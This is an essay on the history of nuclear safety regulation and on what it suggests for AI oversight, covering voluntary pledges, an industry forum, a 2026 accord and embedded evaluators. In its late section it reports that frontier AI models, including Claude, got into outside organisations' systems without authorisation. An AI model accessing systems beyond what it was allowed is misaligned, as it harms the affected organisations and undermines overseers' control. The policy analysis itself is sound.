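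The authorities did not need anyone's permission to respond. They demolished more than 20 villages, removed over 11,000 people, and made farmers slaughter their animals and bury their crops. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* gives a slightly lower total of 10,200 people and notes that some had to wait longer than others to leave. Officials did not explain any of these orders, and the regional press speculated that the strange colours in the sky were polar lights.

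The CIA had a clear picture of the accident by 1960. According to Rabl, it kept quiet to protect the image of the young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about the American plutonium reactors at Hanford. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev first made the accident public in the West in the 1970s. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, by Soran and Stillman of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, rejected his claim that a waste accident had caused the contamination. The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until June 1989, nearly 32 years after it happened.

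Safety supervision stayed inside the Soviet nuclear program for decades. According to Rostechnadzor's *History*, an account by Russia's present regulator, the first radiation safety service began in 1946 at Laboratory No. 2, the program's main research centre. In 1970 the government divided supervision between the weapons ministry, the health ministry and an industrial inspectorate. It created a state committee for nuclear safety on 19 July 1983. SEC NRS's *About centre*, from the regulator's technical support organisation, dates the committee to 1987 instead. That date probably refers to the committee's strengthening after Chernobyl, since the resolution cited there was about making supervision more effective.

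The fourth reactor at Chernobyl, a civil power station, exploded less than three years after the committee's creation. A Soviet commission, whose findings the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published with its second report on the accident, did not consider the committee independent because it belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and generated the electricity. The commission also complained that the regulatory bodies had no basis in law and lacked money and staff. The authorities had approved the reactor although its design broke many of the country's safety rules.

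One fault in the design meant that inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. Soviet engineers discovered this at the Ignalina plant in 1983 but did not correct it. The operators at Chernobyl did not know the causes of a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad. The Soviet state failed to pass on such lessons even though it owned all of these plants and should have found this easy, with no competitors to hide the lessons from.

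At a 1986 meeting in Vienna, Soviet representatives put almost all the blame on the operators and did not reveal the problem with the rods. Specialists from the Soviet nuclear regulator later overturned this account, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

### How long each country took

The table shows the number of years from the founding of each program to the creation of the first safety body outside the organisation that ran the program. Judging these bodies by their legal powers would be a stricter test, which the Soviet committee would arguably fail.

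| Country | Program founded | Who ran it | Who first checked its safety | First separate safety body | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1946 | Ministry of Supply, then the Atomic Energy Authority | The same organisations | Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, 1959 | 13 |
| France | 1945 | CEA | CEA | Service in the industry ministry, 1973 | 28 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | First Main Directorate, then the Ministry of Medium Machine-Building | Units inside the program | State committee, 1983 | 38 |

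These figures understate how long oversight took to develop in all three countries. British inspectors had no power over the Authority's own reactors until the 1990s, more than 40 years after the program began. France took almost 61 years to create a regulator independent of ministers. The Soviet Union collapsed without passing a nuclear energy law, and Russia passed one in November 1995, 50 years after Stalin's decree.

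But counting from the start of a weapons program can also exaggerate the delay. When Lord Mills introduced his bill in 1958, the electricity boards' first nuclear stations were still under construction, and the British regulator was in place before they began operating. The delay affected only the reactors that the Authority already had.

### Secrecy and military urgency

All three programs made bombs, and military secrecy might have shielded them from outside inspection whoever owned them. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reports that in 1989 the Soviet news agency Tass attributed the long silence over the Kyshtym accident to its having happened at a military plant. Military sites were also the last to come under ordinary regulators, if they did at all. In a 2004 decree, the Russian government still kept nuclear weapons and military reactors outside its nuclear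 regulator's remit.

Secrecy explains less about civil reactors. British ministers defended the Authority's exemption, which covered its civil research as well as its military work, by citing scarce experts, delays to research and the convention that the Crown does not license itself. France did not give its civil power stations an independent regulator until 2006. At Chernobyl, the pressure came from electricity targets, which the Soviet commission called a dominating principle of nuclear power management.

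Secrecy also varied greatly between governments that owned their nuclear programs. Windscale and Mayak were both military sites, but Macmillan published an account of the Windscale fire within a month, while Moscow waited almost 32 years to do the same for the accident at Mayak. Ownership gave both governments the chance to hide a failure, but the British government could hide much less because Macmillan had to answer questions in Parliament and the public already knew about the fire.

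State ownership also had defenders, including Roy Mason, a Labour MP from a coal-mining background. He told the Commons in July 1959 that the industry's good safety record was "one of the great benefits" of starting under state control, and he wished coal mining had begun the same way. The full Penney report was still secret, so MPs were judging the record without some of the most important evidence. People harmed by a state reactor did have one clear advantage, because the Authority's liability was unlimited. A licensed operator had to cover claims only up to £5 million, and Parliament would decide what to do about anything above that.

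The British electricity boards are the best evidence that public ownership does not in itself prevent effective oversight. The state owned them, but the inspectorate could still refuse them a licence or stop their building work. The Authority escaped these controls because it ran reactors, advised ministers on safety and employed nearly everyone qualified to check its work. A private company in the same position would be just as hard to inspect, although a government would have less reason to protect it from embarrassment.

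## Private nuclear power in the United States after 1954

In August 1954, Congress allowed privately owned reactors, which it had banned eight years earlier. This change is the closest thing to a fair test of how ownership affects oversight, because the technology, the country and the agency in charge stayed the same. The test is imperfect because the new owners wanted to sell electricity, while the government had mainly wanted bombs.

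Companies had been asking for access to the government's reactor data, but Congress acted mostly for foreign policy reasons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes officials who feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian reactors. Forecasts at the time showed no urgent need for nuclear electricity.

### What the 1954 Act changed

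Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, a company could own a reactor if it had a licence from the AEC. Building or possessing one without a licence was a crime. A commercial licence could last up to 40 years, and no company under foreign control could hold one. Applicants had to agree to follow the AEC's safety rules and to give it the technical information it needed. Reactor operators also needed individual licences.

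For ten years, private companies could own reactors but had to borrow the fuel from the government for a fee. The government kept title to all "special nuclear material", the law's new name for fissionable material. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the AEC could suspend licences, take the fuel back or order a plant to run, though it had to pay compensation for any damage.

Congress ended mandatory government ownership of reactor fuel in August 1964. President Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". Under *Public Law 88-489* (1964), the AEC could sell fuel to power companies but not lease it to them after 1970, and it had to end their existing leases by the middle of 1973. Private ownership of the fuel, which had been illegal until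 1964, was then compulsory for these companies.

The government lost little control by giving up ownership of nuclear fuel. Companies still needed a licence to own, move or import the material, and Congress stated that it was not reducing the AEC's authority to regulate. This is fairly good evidence that a government can control a dangerous material without owning it. But the government still controlled the supply of enriched uranium, because it owned the enrichment plants and power companies paid it to enrich their uranium.

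### From application to operation

The AEC created a regulatory staff soon after the 1954 Act passed. A company that wanted a reactor went through these steps:

1. It sent the AEC an application describing the site, the design, the safety features and its plans for running the reactor.
2. The AEC's staff reviewed the application. So did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts.
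3. The commissioners granted a construction permit if they had "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk to the public.
4. The company built the reactor and submitted a final report on its hazards.
5. The commissioners decided whether the finished reactor would adequately protect the public, and if so granted an operating licence.

A company could therefore start building before anyone had settled all the safety questions. The AEC knew this was debatable, but reactor designs were changing quickly and it saw no other way to get plants built soon. It also worried about overregulating. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

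Companies were in less of a hurry than the government. Nuclear electricity was certain to cost more than electricity from coal, and nobody expected quick profits. In January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for them in its laboratories and to waive fuel charges for seven years. By August, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build reactors.

Democrats on Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought this was too slow. In 1956 two of them introduced a bill that would have required the AEC to build six pilot power plants itself, but it failed narrowly. The AEC's leaders wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, so they needed private reactors as evidence that companies could do it.

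### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build what became the Enrico Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from the centre of Toledo. The reactor was a fast breeder, which would convert ordinary uranium into plutonium and so produce about 1.2 times as much fissionable material as it consumed. Engineers knew much less about breeders than about the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications.

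The advisory committee told the commissioners that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be confident the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It also doubted that the company could answer its questions on schedule.

Congress learned of these doubts more or less by accident. In June 1956 the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee accused the company of having no intention of building anything. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, replied that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed what the advisers had concluded. The AEC offered the Joint Committee a copy of the advisers' report on condition that it stay confidential, but the committee refused. The governor of Michigan also asked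 for a copy, and the AEC turned him down.

The commissioners approved the permit on 2 August by three votes to one, with Murray against. Their staff was more optimistic than the advisers, because the company had promised to run tests. "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," said Harold Vance, who voted in favour. He thought the questions would very probably be resolved, and that waiting for the answers might delay an important program. The permit was conditional, so the company still had to show the final design was safe before operating the reactor.

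At the end of August three labour unions, including the car workers' union, asked to intervene. The AEC held hearings for seven months in 1957, then confirmed the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959. In June 1960 a federal appeals court set the permit aside, ruling that the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure, and that the AEC could leave its final judgement on safety until the company asked to operate the reactor. The unions feared that by then the AEC would be unable to ignore the money the company had spent. Brennan replied that the company was building at its own risk, and that the AEC had conceded it could not consider the investment.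 Industry representatives had complained to Congress about this risk in 1954 and 1955, but Congress did not change the law.

In a dissent that Justice Hugo Black joined, Justice William O. Douglas wrote that he did not believe officials would behave this way. Once a company had spent millions, he argued, the momentum would be on its side, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" He was probably right about the pressure, but it would be greater still on a government that had built the reactor with its own money. Under private ownership, someone other than the government would at least bear the loss if the AEC refused.

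The AEC eventually let the reactor operate. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

The table sets the Fermi reactor beside the test reactor that the AEC moved to Idaho in 1949.

| Step | Government test reactor | Private Fermi reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Review by expert advisers | Yes | Yes |
| Permit to build | No, the AEC approved its own plan | Yes |
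| Right of outsiders to a hearing | No | Yes, and the unions used it |
| Court case | None | Five years from permit to final ruling |
| Licence to operate | No | Yes, with a public hearing at each increase towards full power |

The 1954 Act shows that ownership made the difference, which the table alone does not show because the two reactors came under different laws. Congress exempted contractors from licensing when they built reactors for the AEC. In 1956 a company needed a permit and then a licence for its own reactor, but neither for an identical one it was building for the AEC. Other civilian agencies had to apply just as companies did, so the exemption depended on whether the AEC itself was the owner.

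Private ownership thus gave the public rights that people near a government reactor did not have. The extra steps did little to delay this reactor, because the AEC took only seven months to grant the permit and kept it in force during the hearings. Opponents had more success elsewhere, as protests in 1963 and 1964 helped to stop one plant in the middle of New York City and another near the San Andreas fault in California.

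### The Price-Anderson Act

A reactor accident might bankrupt a private owner, which, unlike a government, could not pay for the damage out of taxes. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover for each reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but a serious accident might cost much more than that. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would finish its Indian Point plant near New York but would not load the fuel without a solution to the insurance problem. Francis McCune, a General Electric executive, told the Joint Committee in 1957 that his company would stop work on the Dresden plant without a law addressing this problem.

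Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that August. The government would cover up to $500 million of damage on top of the $60 million from private insurers, and the owner would not be liable for damage beyond that total. Congress could vote more money after an accident but did not have to. According to Walker and Wellock, Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". The AEC had at first opposed naming any figure, because nobody had a reliable way to estimate the damage.

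Congress gave two reasons for the law, protecting the public and encouraging the industry, and both are still in the U.S. Code. People living near a reactor gained a fund that would pay them even if the owner went bankrupt. In exchange, they or the taxpayer would bear any loss above $560 million, and the owner had less to fear from a very large accident. Walker and Wellock consider the law largely promotional. State ownership avoids this bargain, as in Britain, where the Atomic Energy Authority's liability was unlimited.

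But the companies' need for insurance also gave Congress something to bargain with. After the Fermi permit, Anderson wanted to establish the advisory committee in law, publish its reports on licence applications, and require a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three ideas, but it badly wanted the insurance bill and gave in when Anderson attached them to it. If the government had owned all the reactors, it would have had no reason to pass the insurance law, and Anderson would have needed another way to get his reforms passed.

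### Rapid growth and the end of the AEC

Competition soon strained the licensing system. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million, expecting to lose money but win customers, and Westinghouse began making similar offers. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. By the time Oyster Creek opened in 1969, the AEC had issued permits for 38 larger reactors, although most operating experience came from much smaller ones.

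The United States had a licensing law before it had a nuclear industry, but it had too few regulators to apply the law once the industry grew rapidly. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its licensing and inspection work grew about sevenfold. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

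The AEC also promoted the industry it regulated. Congress had given it both jobs in 1954, along with making weapons. After the Fermi dispute, the Joint Committee's staff considered separate agencies but advised against them, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for regulation alone. In 1961 the AEC gave its regulators their own director, but the conflict remained. When small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core, the AEC tried to keep the results even from the Joint Committee. It was seeking support for new breeder reactors at the time, and had diverted money to them from safety research on the water-cooled reactors that utilities were buying. Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency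 took over research, promotion and weapons.

The United States took 28 years from the 1946 Act to create a safety regulator outside the organisation that ran its nuclear program. France took just as long with state-owned reactors, and Britain took 13 years. Private ownership led to licences and hearings early, but it does not seem to have led to an independent regulator any sooner.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

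On 28 March 1979 a pump stopped at one of the Three Mile Island reactors near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut down automatically. A valve then stuck open, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Little radiation reached the public. According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the industry association NEI, a federal appeals court dismissed the claims of 2,000 people in 2003 because they had not shown that they received a harmful dose.

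Within months of the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required it. William Lee, the chairman of its board, explained why to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in March 1980, in a meeting recorded in *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). He said that in the weeks after the accident, industry leaders realised they had treated obeying the regulations as the same thing as being safe.

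INPO began with a budget of $11 million for 1980. Its first president was Dennis Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*. At the time of the NRC meeting he had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from the industry, and was planning six teams to inspect plants. The teams would examine management, training, maintenance, emergency plans and the condition of the equipment, and would watch operators at work. Wilkinson wanted each team to include someone on loan from a utility, so that utilities could learn from other companies' plants.

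INPO executive Jeff Place says in an interview that the organisation now has about 300 staff and 60 people on loan (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). When its inspectors find a weakness, they document the causes and work with the plant to correct it. INPO monitors every plant continuously and gives more attention to those that perform badly. Just under 70 per cent of plants are in the category that needs the least attention, and INPO aims to raise that to 90 per cent by 2030.

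Much of INPO's influence comes from peer pressure. Its board consists of utility chief executives, and companies can compare their plants with the rest of the industry. They have good reason to care about each other's performance, because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. Devanney, a nuclear advocate, adds that they also have a financial reason, because the Price-Anderson Act made the plants each other's insurers. The act did so only after Congress amended the 1957 law in 1975 to require every reactor owner to contribute to the damages after a serious accident.

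Insurance also gives INPO some power over individual companies. Lee told the NRC that INPO would certify which plants were eligible for a new policy covering the cost of replacement power after an accident. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers still refer to INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney thinks it would be nearly impossible to insure an American plant that did not belong to INPO. So although INPO membership is legally voluntary, an existing utility could hardly leave.

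Unlike the NRC, INPO cannot shut down a reactor. In March 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the plant's managers had not changed enough. The NRC relies on INPO for some of its own work. INPO runs the system that accredits the training programs federal rules require of utilities, and the NRC checks that system every year. Five-member panels make the accreditation decisions, and three members must come from outside the utilities.

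Ho Nieh, the chair of the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he credits INPO for today's high levels of safety. Nieh is well informed, but he has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend a plan for fewer NRC inspections. Camacho also cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power. These results matter to the owners as well as the public, since even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to Place.

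INPO's contribution is difficult to separate from the other changes after 1979. The NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and owners had a growing financial interest in keeping their plants running. No American utility stayed outside INPO, so there is no comparison group. INPO probably helped a good deal, but the evidence does not show that it would have worked without a regulator backing it.

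Critics object that INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. Its defenders reply, plausibly, that operators will be more honest about mistakes if the reports stay private. But people who live near a plant cannot find out what the most thorough inspectors thought of it, and outsiders cannot easily check whether INPO is too lenient with the companies that fund it. A campaign group sued for reports that INPO had shared with the NRC, and lost in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). The appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold information that a company or organisation gave it voluntarily and would not normally publish. The NRC would have had to meet a stricter test to keep the reports secret if it had used its legal powers to demand them.

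### Advantages that AI regulators lack

Private nuclear power was in several ways easier to oversee than private AI. In 1954, when Congress required a licence for every reactor, no American company owned a nuclear power plant, so none had a business to defend. Companies saw the licence as permission to enter a field that had been closed to them, whereas a licensing law for AI would restrict existing businesses.

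The material was also scarce and easy to count. Private companies needed a licence to make their own, and a power reactor takes years to build and is hard to hide. AI models, by comparison, are easy to copy.

The nuclear companies needed the government, which had the fuel, most of the research and the money to back their insurance. The Atomic Energy Commission had been running reactors for years before it had to review a private one. AI companies, by contrast, know more about the technology than the officials who might regulate them.

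Some writers nevertheless see the 1954 Act as a model for AI. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic argue that AI needs clear, centralised federal rules that encourage commercial development, as the AEC's rules did for nuclear power. The case for a single federal licensing body is reasonable. But the AEC's enthusiasm for commercial development led it to approve the Fermi reactor over its advisers' doubts, and after 20 years Congress ended the agency's dual role of promoting and regulating nuclear power.

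INPO needed no law, but AI companies may still find it hard to copy. Its members all held licences that the NRC could suspend, whereas the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own safety body, is not backed by a licensing agency. Most utilities also served customers in their own territories, so they could share safety information without helping a rival.

Today's nuclear start-ups are more like AI companies, because they compete for investors and have designs to protect. INPO has had to negotiate non-disclosure agreements before some would talk to it. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in the Energy Department's pilot program for new reactors belonged to INPO's program for suppliers. It may be too early to judge their participation, since many start-ups have never built a reactor and several say they might join later. An adviser to one start-up, Aalo Atomics, said the company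 could not fully commit to INPO's framework until it knew what the NRC would require.

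## Company pledges, an industry forum and invited inspectors

An American company that wanted to run a nuclear reactor in the 1950s had to get a licence first. AI companies trained and sold their most capable models without asking anyone's permission, so when governments began to worry about the risks, they mostly had to ask the companies to cooperate. The companies responded with voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges them to make or keep. Four of them also chose to found a safety association, and in 2026 two chose to invite outside inspectors in.

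### Promises made in 2023, 2024 and 2026

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The aim was to make sure that AI products are safe before the companies release them, according to Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree* (2023). The newsletter article *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* reports that officials wrote the terms in consultation with the companies, and that the companies may already have been following most of them. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

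The companies made eight commitments. They would have staff and outsiders try to make their models do dangerous things, a practice called red-teaming. They would share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They would also reward outsiders for reporting flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The last two, vaguer commitments were to research risks to society and to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

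The July version of these promises covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company behind the leaders could release a new model that the promises didn't cover. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. Neither version applied to models already in use.

The next set of promises came from an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists 16 signers from Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish an outline of how it would measure the risks of its most capable models. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that "in the extreme" the companies had promised not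 to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Each signer decides for itself what counts as sufficient, a decision that a regulator would make if it had the power to stop a release.

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that by the summer of 2026 their models had reached systems outside their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects these incidents to the agreement that President Trump and six technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

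Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also makes sure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording that the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces.
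2. It gives an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. It brings in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the same controls.
4. It sets up an independent committee of its board of directors, which receives reports from the staff and both sets of auditors and sees that the company acts on them.

This is close to how companies listed on a stock exchange check their accounts, except that American law requires those companies to have an outside audit and sets rules for who counts as an independent auditor. An AI company that signed the accord chooses its own auditor, and the findings go to its own board. None of the four layers requires the company to publish them.

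| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 16 companies by July 2024 | 16 companies from four regions | Six companies and the president |
| Main safety duty | Red-team new models | Measure the risks of frontier models | Monitor models in training and use |
| What a company must publish | Capabilities, limits and safety tests | Its method of measuring risk | Nothing under the four layers |
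| Promise to stop | No | Yes, if it cannot reduce the risks enough | No |
| Who checks | Nobody | The company | The company's chosen auditor and its board |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

The 2026 accord provides for checks on whether companies' safeguards work. The 2023 commitments included a promise to red-team models with outside help, but no such checks. The accord is weaker in almost every other respect. It omits the 2023 promises to report publicly, share information with governments and protect model weights, although those promises still stand for the companies that made them. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord.

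The accord provides for very little policing of one company by another, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "really gonna be policing each other", as IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) reports. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices, but no company may examine another's controls.

Six weeks later, on 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits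 on risk. The alerts would be a useful addition, because nothing in the White House accord obliges a company to warn its competitors or a government.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their 2023 pledges. A year later, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers about their progress, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information.

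Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed the companies more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators covering cybersecurity practices, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company earned a point for each indicator if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

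The average company scored 53 per cent.

| Company | Score | Signed | In the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% | July 2023 | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | September 2023 | No |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% | September 2023 | No |
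| Cohere | 43% | September 2023 | No |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% | September 2023 | No |
| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 | No |
| Apple | 13% | July 2024 | No |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies each earned at most two of the three points. The next-lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding people who report flaws, where eight companies scored zero.

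A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, so a company that protected its model weights well but disclosed nothing about it would have scored zero on weight security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that publishing every detail of a security system could weaken it. But they point out that for every indicator on weights, at least one company had publicly disclosed something useful.

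Other scores are probably too generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, and most of that half got the points automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing body because they had joined a consortium at the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing centre, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing confidential information with the government, which they did through testing agreements.

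It is also unclear how much the pledges changed. Every company reported what its models could do, which is good marketing as well as good safety practice. To measure the pledges' effect, we would need to know what each company would have done without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that signers report publicly after six months on what they did. That would help, though a company could still take credit for actions it had already planned.

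OpenAI missed five points, and one of them, for empowering its trust and safety team, looks more significant now. Only Google and Inflection earned that point. On the day of the 2026 accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A single indicator from 2024 did not predict this. But the accord's second and fourth layers are meant for this kind of failure, and they should help if worried employees can get their warnings to the board committee.

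Researchers would find it harder to score companies on the 2026 accord because its reports go to the board. Wang and colleagues could work from published documents because companies had promised to publish some.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Within a week of the July 2023 announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would form the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit association. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* lists its aims, including safety research, best practices for developing and releasing frontier models, and sharing information with lawmakers, academics and other companies. In October 2023 the founders and several philanthropic backers announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024.

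Much of the Forum's published work consists of technical reports on how a company might put a safety framework into practice. These frameworks are the main thing that companies promised in Seoul, so the Forum has been helping its members keep that promise. Members also use the Forum to tell each other about risks. Wang and colleagues gave only seven companies a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, mostly because those companies belong to the Forum.

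Forum members averaged 74 per cent in the study, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. The Forum may not explain the difference, because all six members also signed the commitments in the first round, and they include some of the richest companies in the world. Inflection, the best comparison, signed in the first round but did not join the Forum, and scored 37 per cent, but a single small company is weak evidence. Companies that already took safety seriously, or could afford to document it, were probably also the ones that joined.

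A voluntary industry body can do much more than the Forum does. In the American nuclear industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects its members, which the Forum does not do. AI companies also do not need the Forum's approval to buy insurance or sell a model.

The utilities also had to share the cost of each other's serious accidents. If one AI company's model breaks into a hospital's computers, the other members of the Forum owe nothing and might even win over that company's customers.

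Every American nuclear utility also joined INPO, while xAI and Nvidia, which both signed the 2026 accord, were not in the Forum at the end of 2024. An association that covers only part of an industry can raise its members' standards, but the companies that most need to improve may never join.

AI companies share one motive with the utilities, the fear that a single accident will turn the public against them all. The 2026 incidents may have strengthened that fear. Zuckerberg, whose company was one of the three that had disclosed an incident, described the accord as something "the whole industry could come to". The fear may be enough to get rivals to agree on principles, but it is less likely to persuade Google to let OpenAI's engineers inspect its laboratories, especially since each company's laboratories hold its most valuable secrets.

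### Inspectors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A company can more easily let in an outside organisation that has no products than a competitor. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station inside banks, and said Anthropic would go first.

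Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and less freedom to publish.

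Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, because some of the information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic reasons that evaluators who have seen the confidential material can tell the public whether the company's conclusions are sound. It adds that these evaluators should not own shares in the company they are evaluating.

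The announcement built on METR's 2025 review of one of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained further confidential evidence in writing and in conversation, and commented on what Anthropic had removed. Employee-like access should let METR go beyond judging a document and notice things that nobody at the company thought to write down.

Redactions can limit what the public learns. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment quotes the company's explanation that it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR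 could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence that it could not discuss.

Readers therefore got METR's conclusions but had to take many of the reasons on trust, which is unsatisfying, especially because much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. METR still published more than INPO does about a nuclear plant, but INPO's openness matters less because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also inspect the plant and shut it down.

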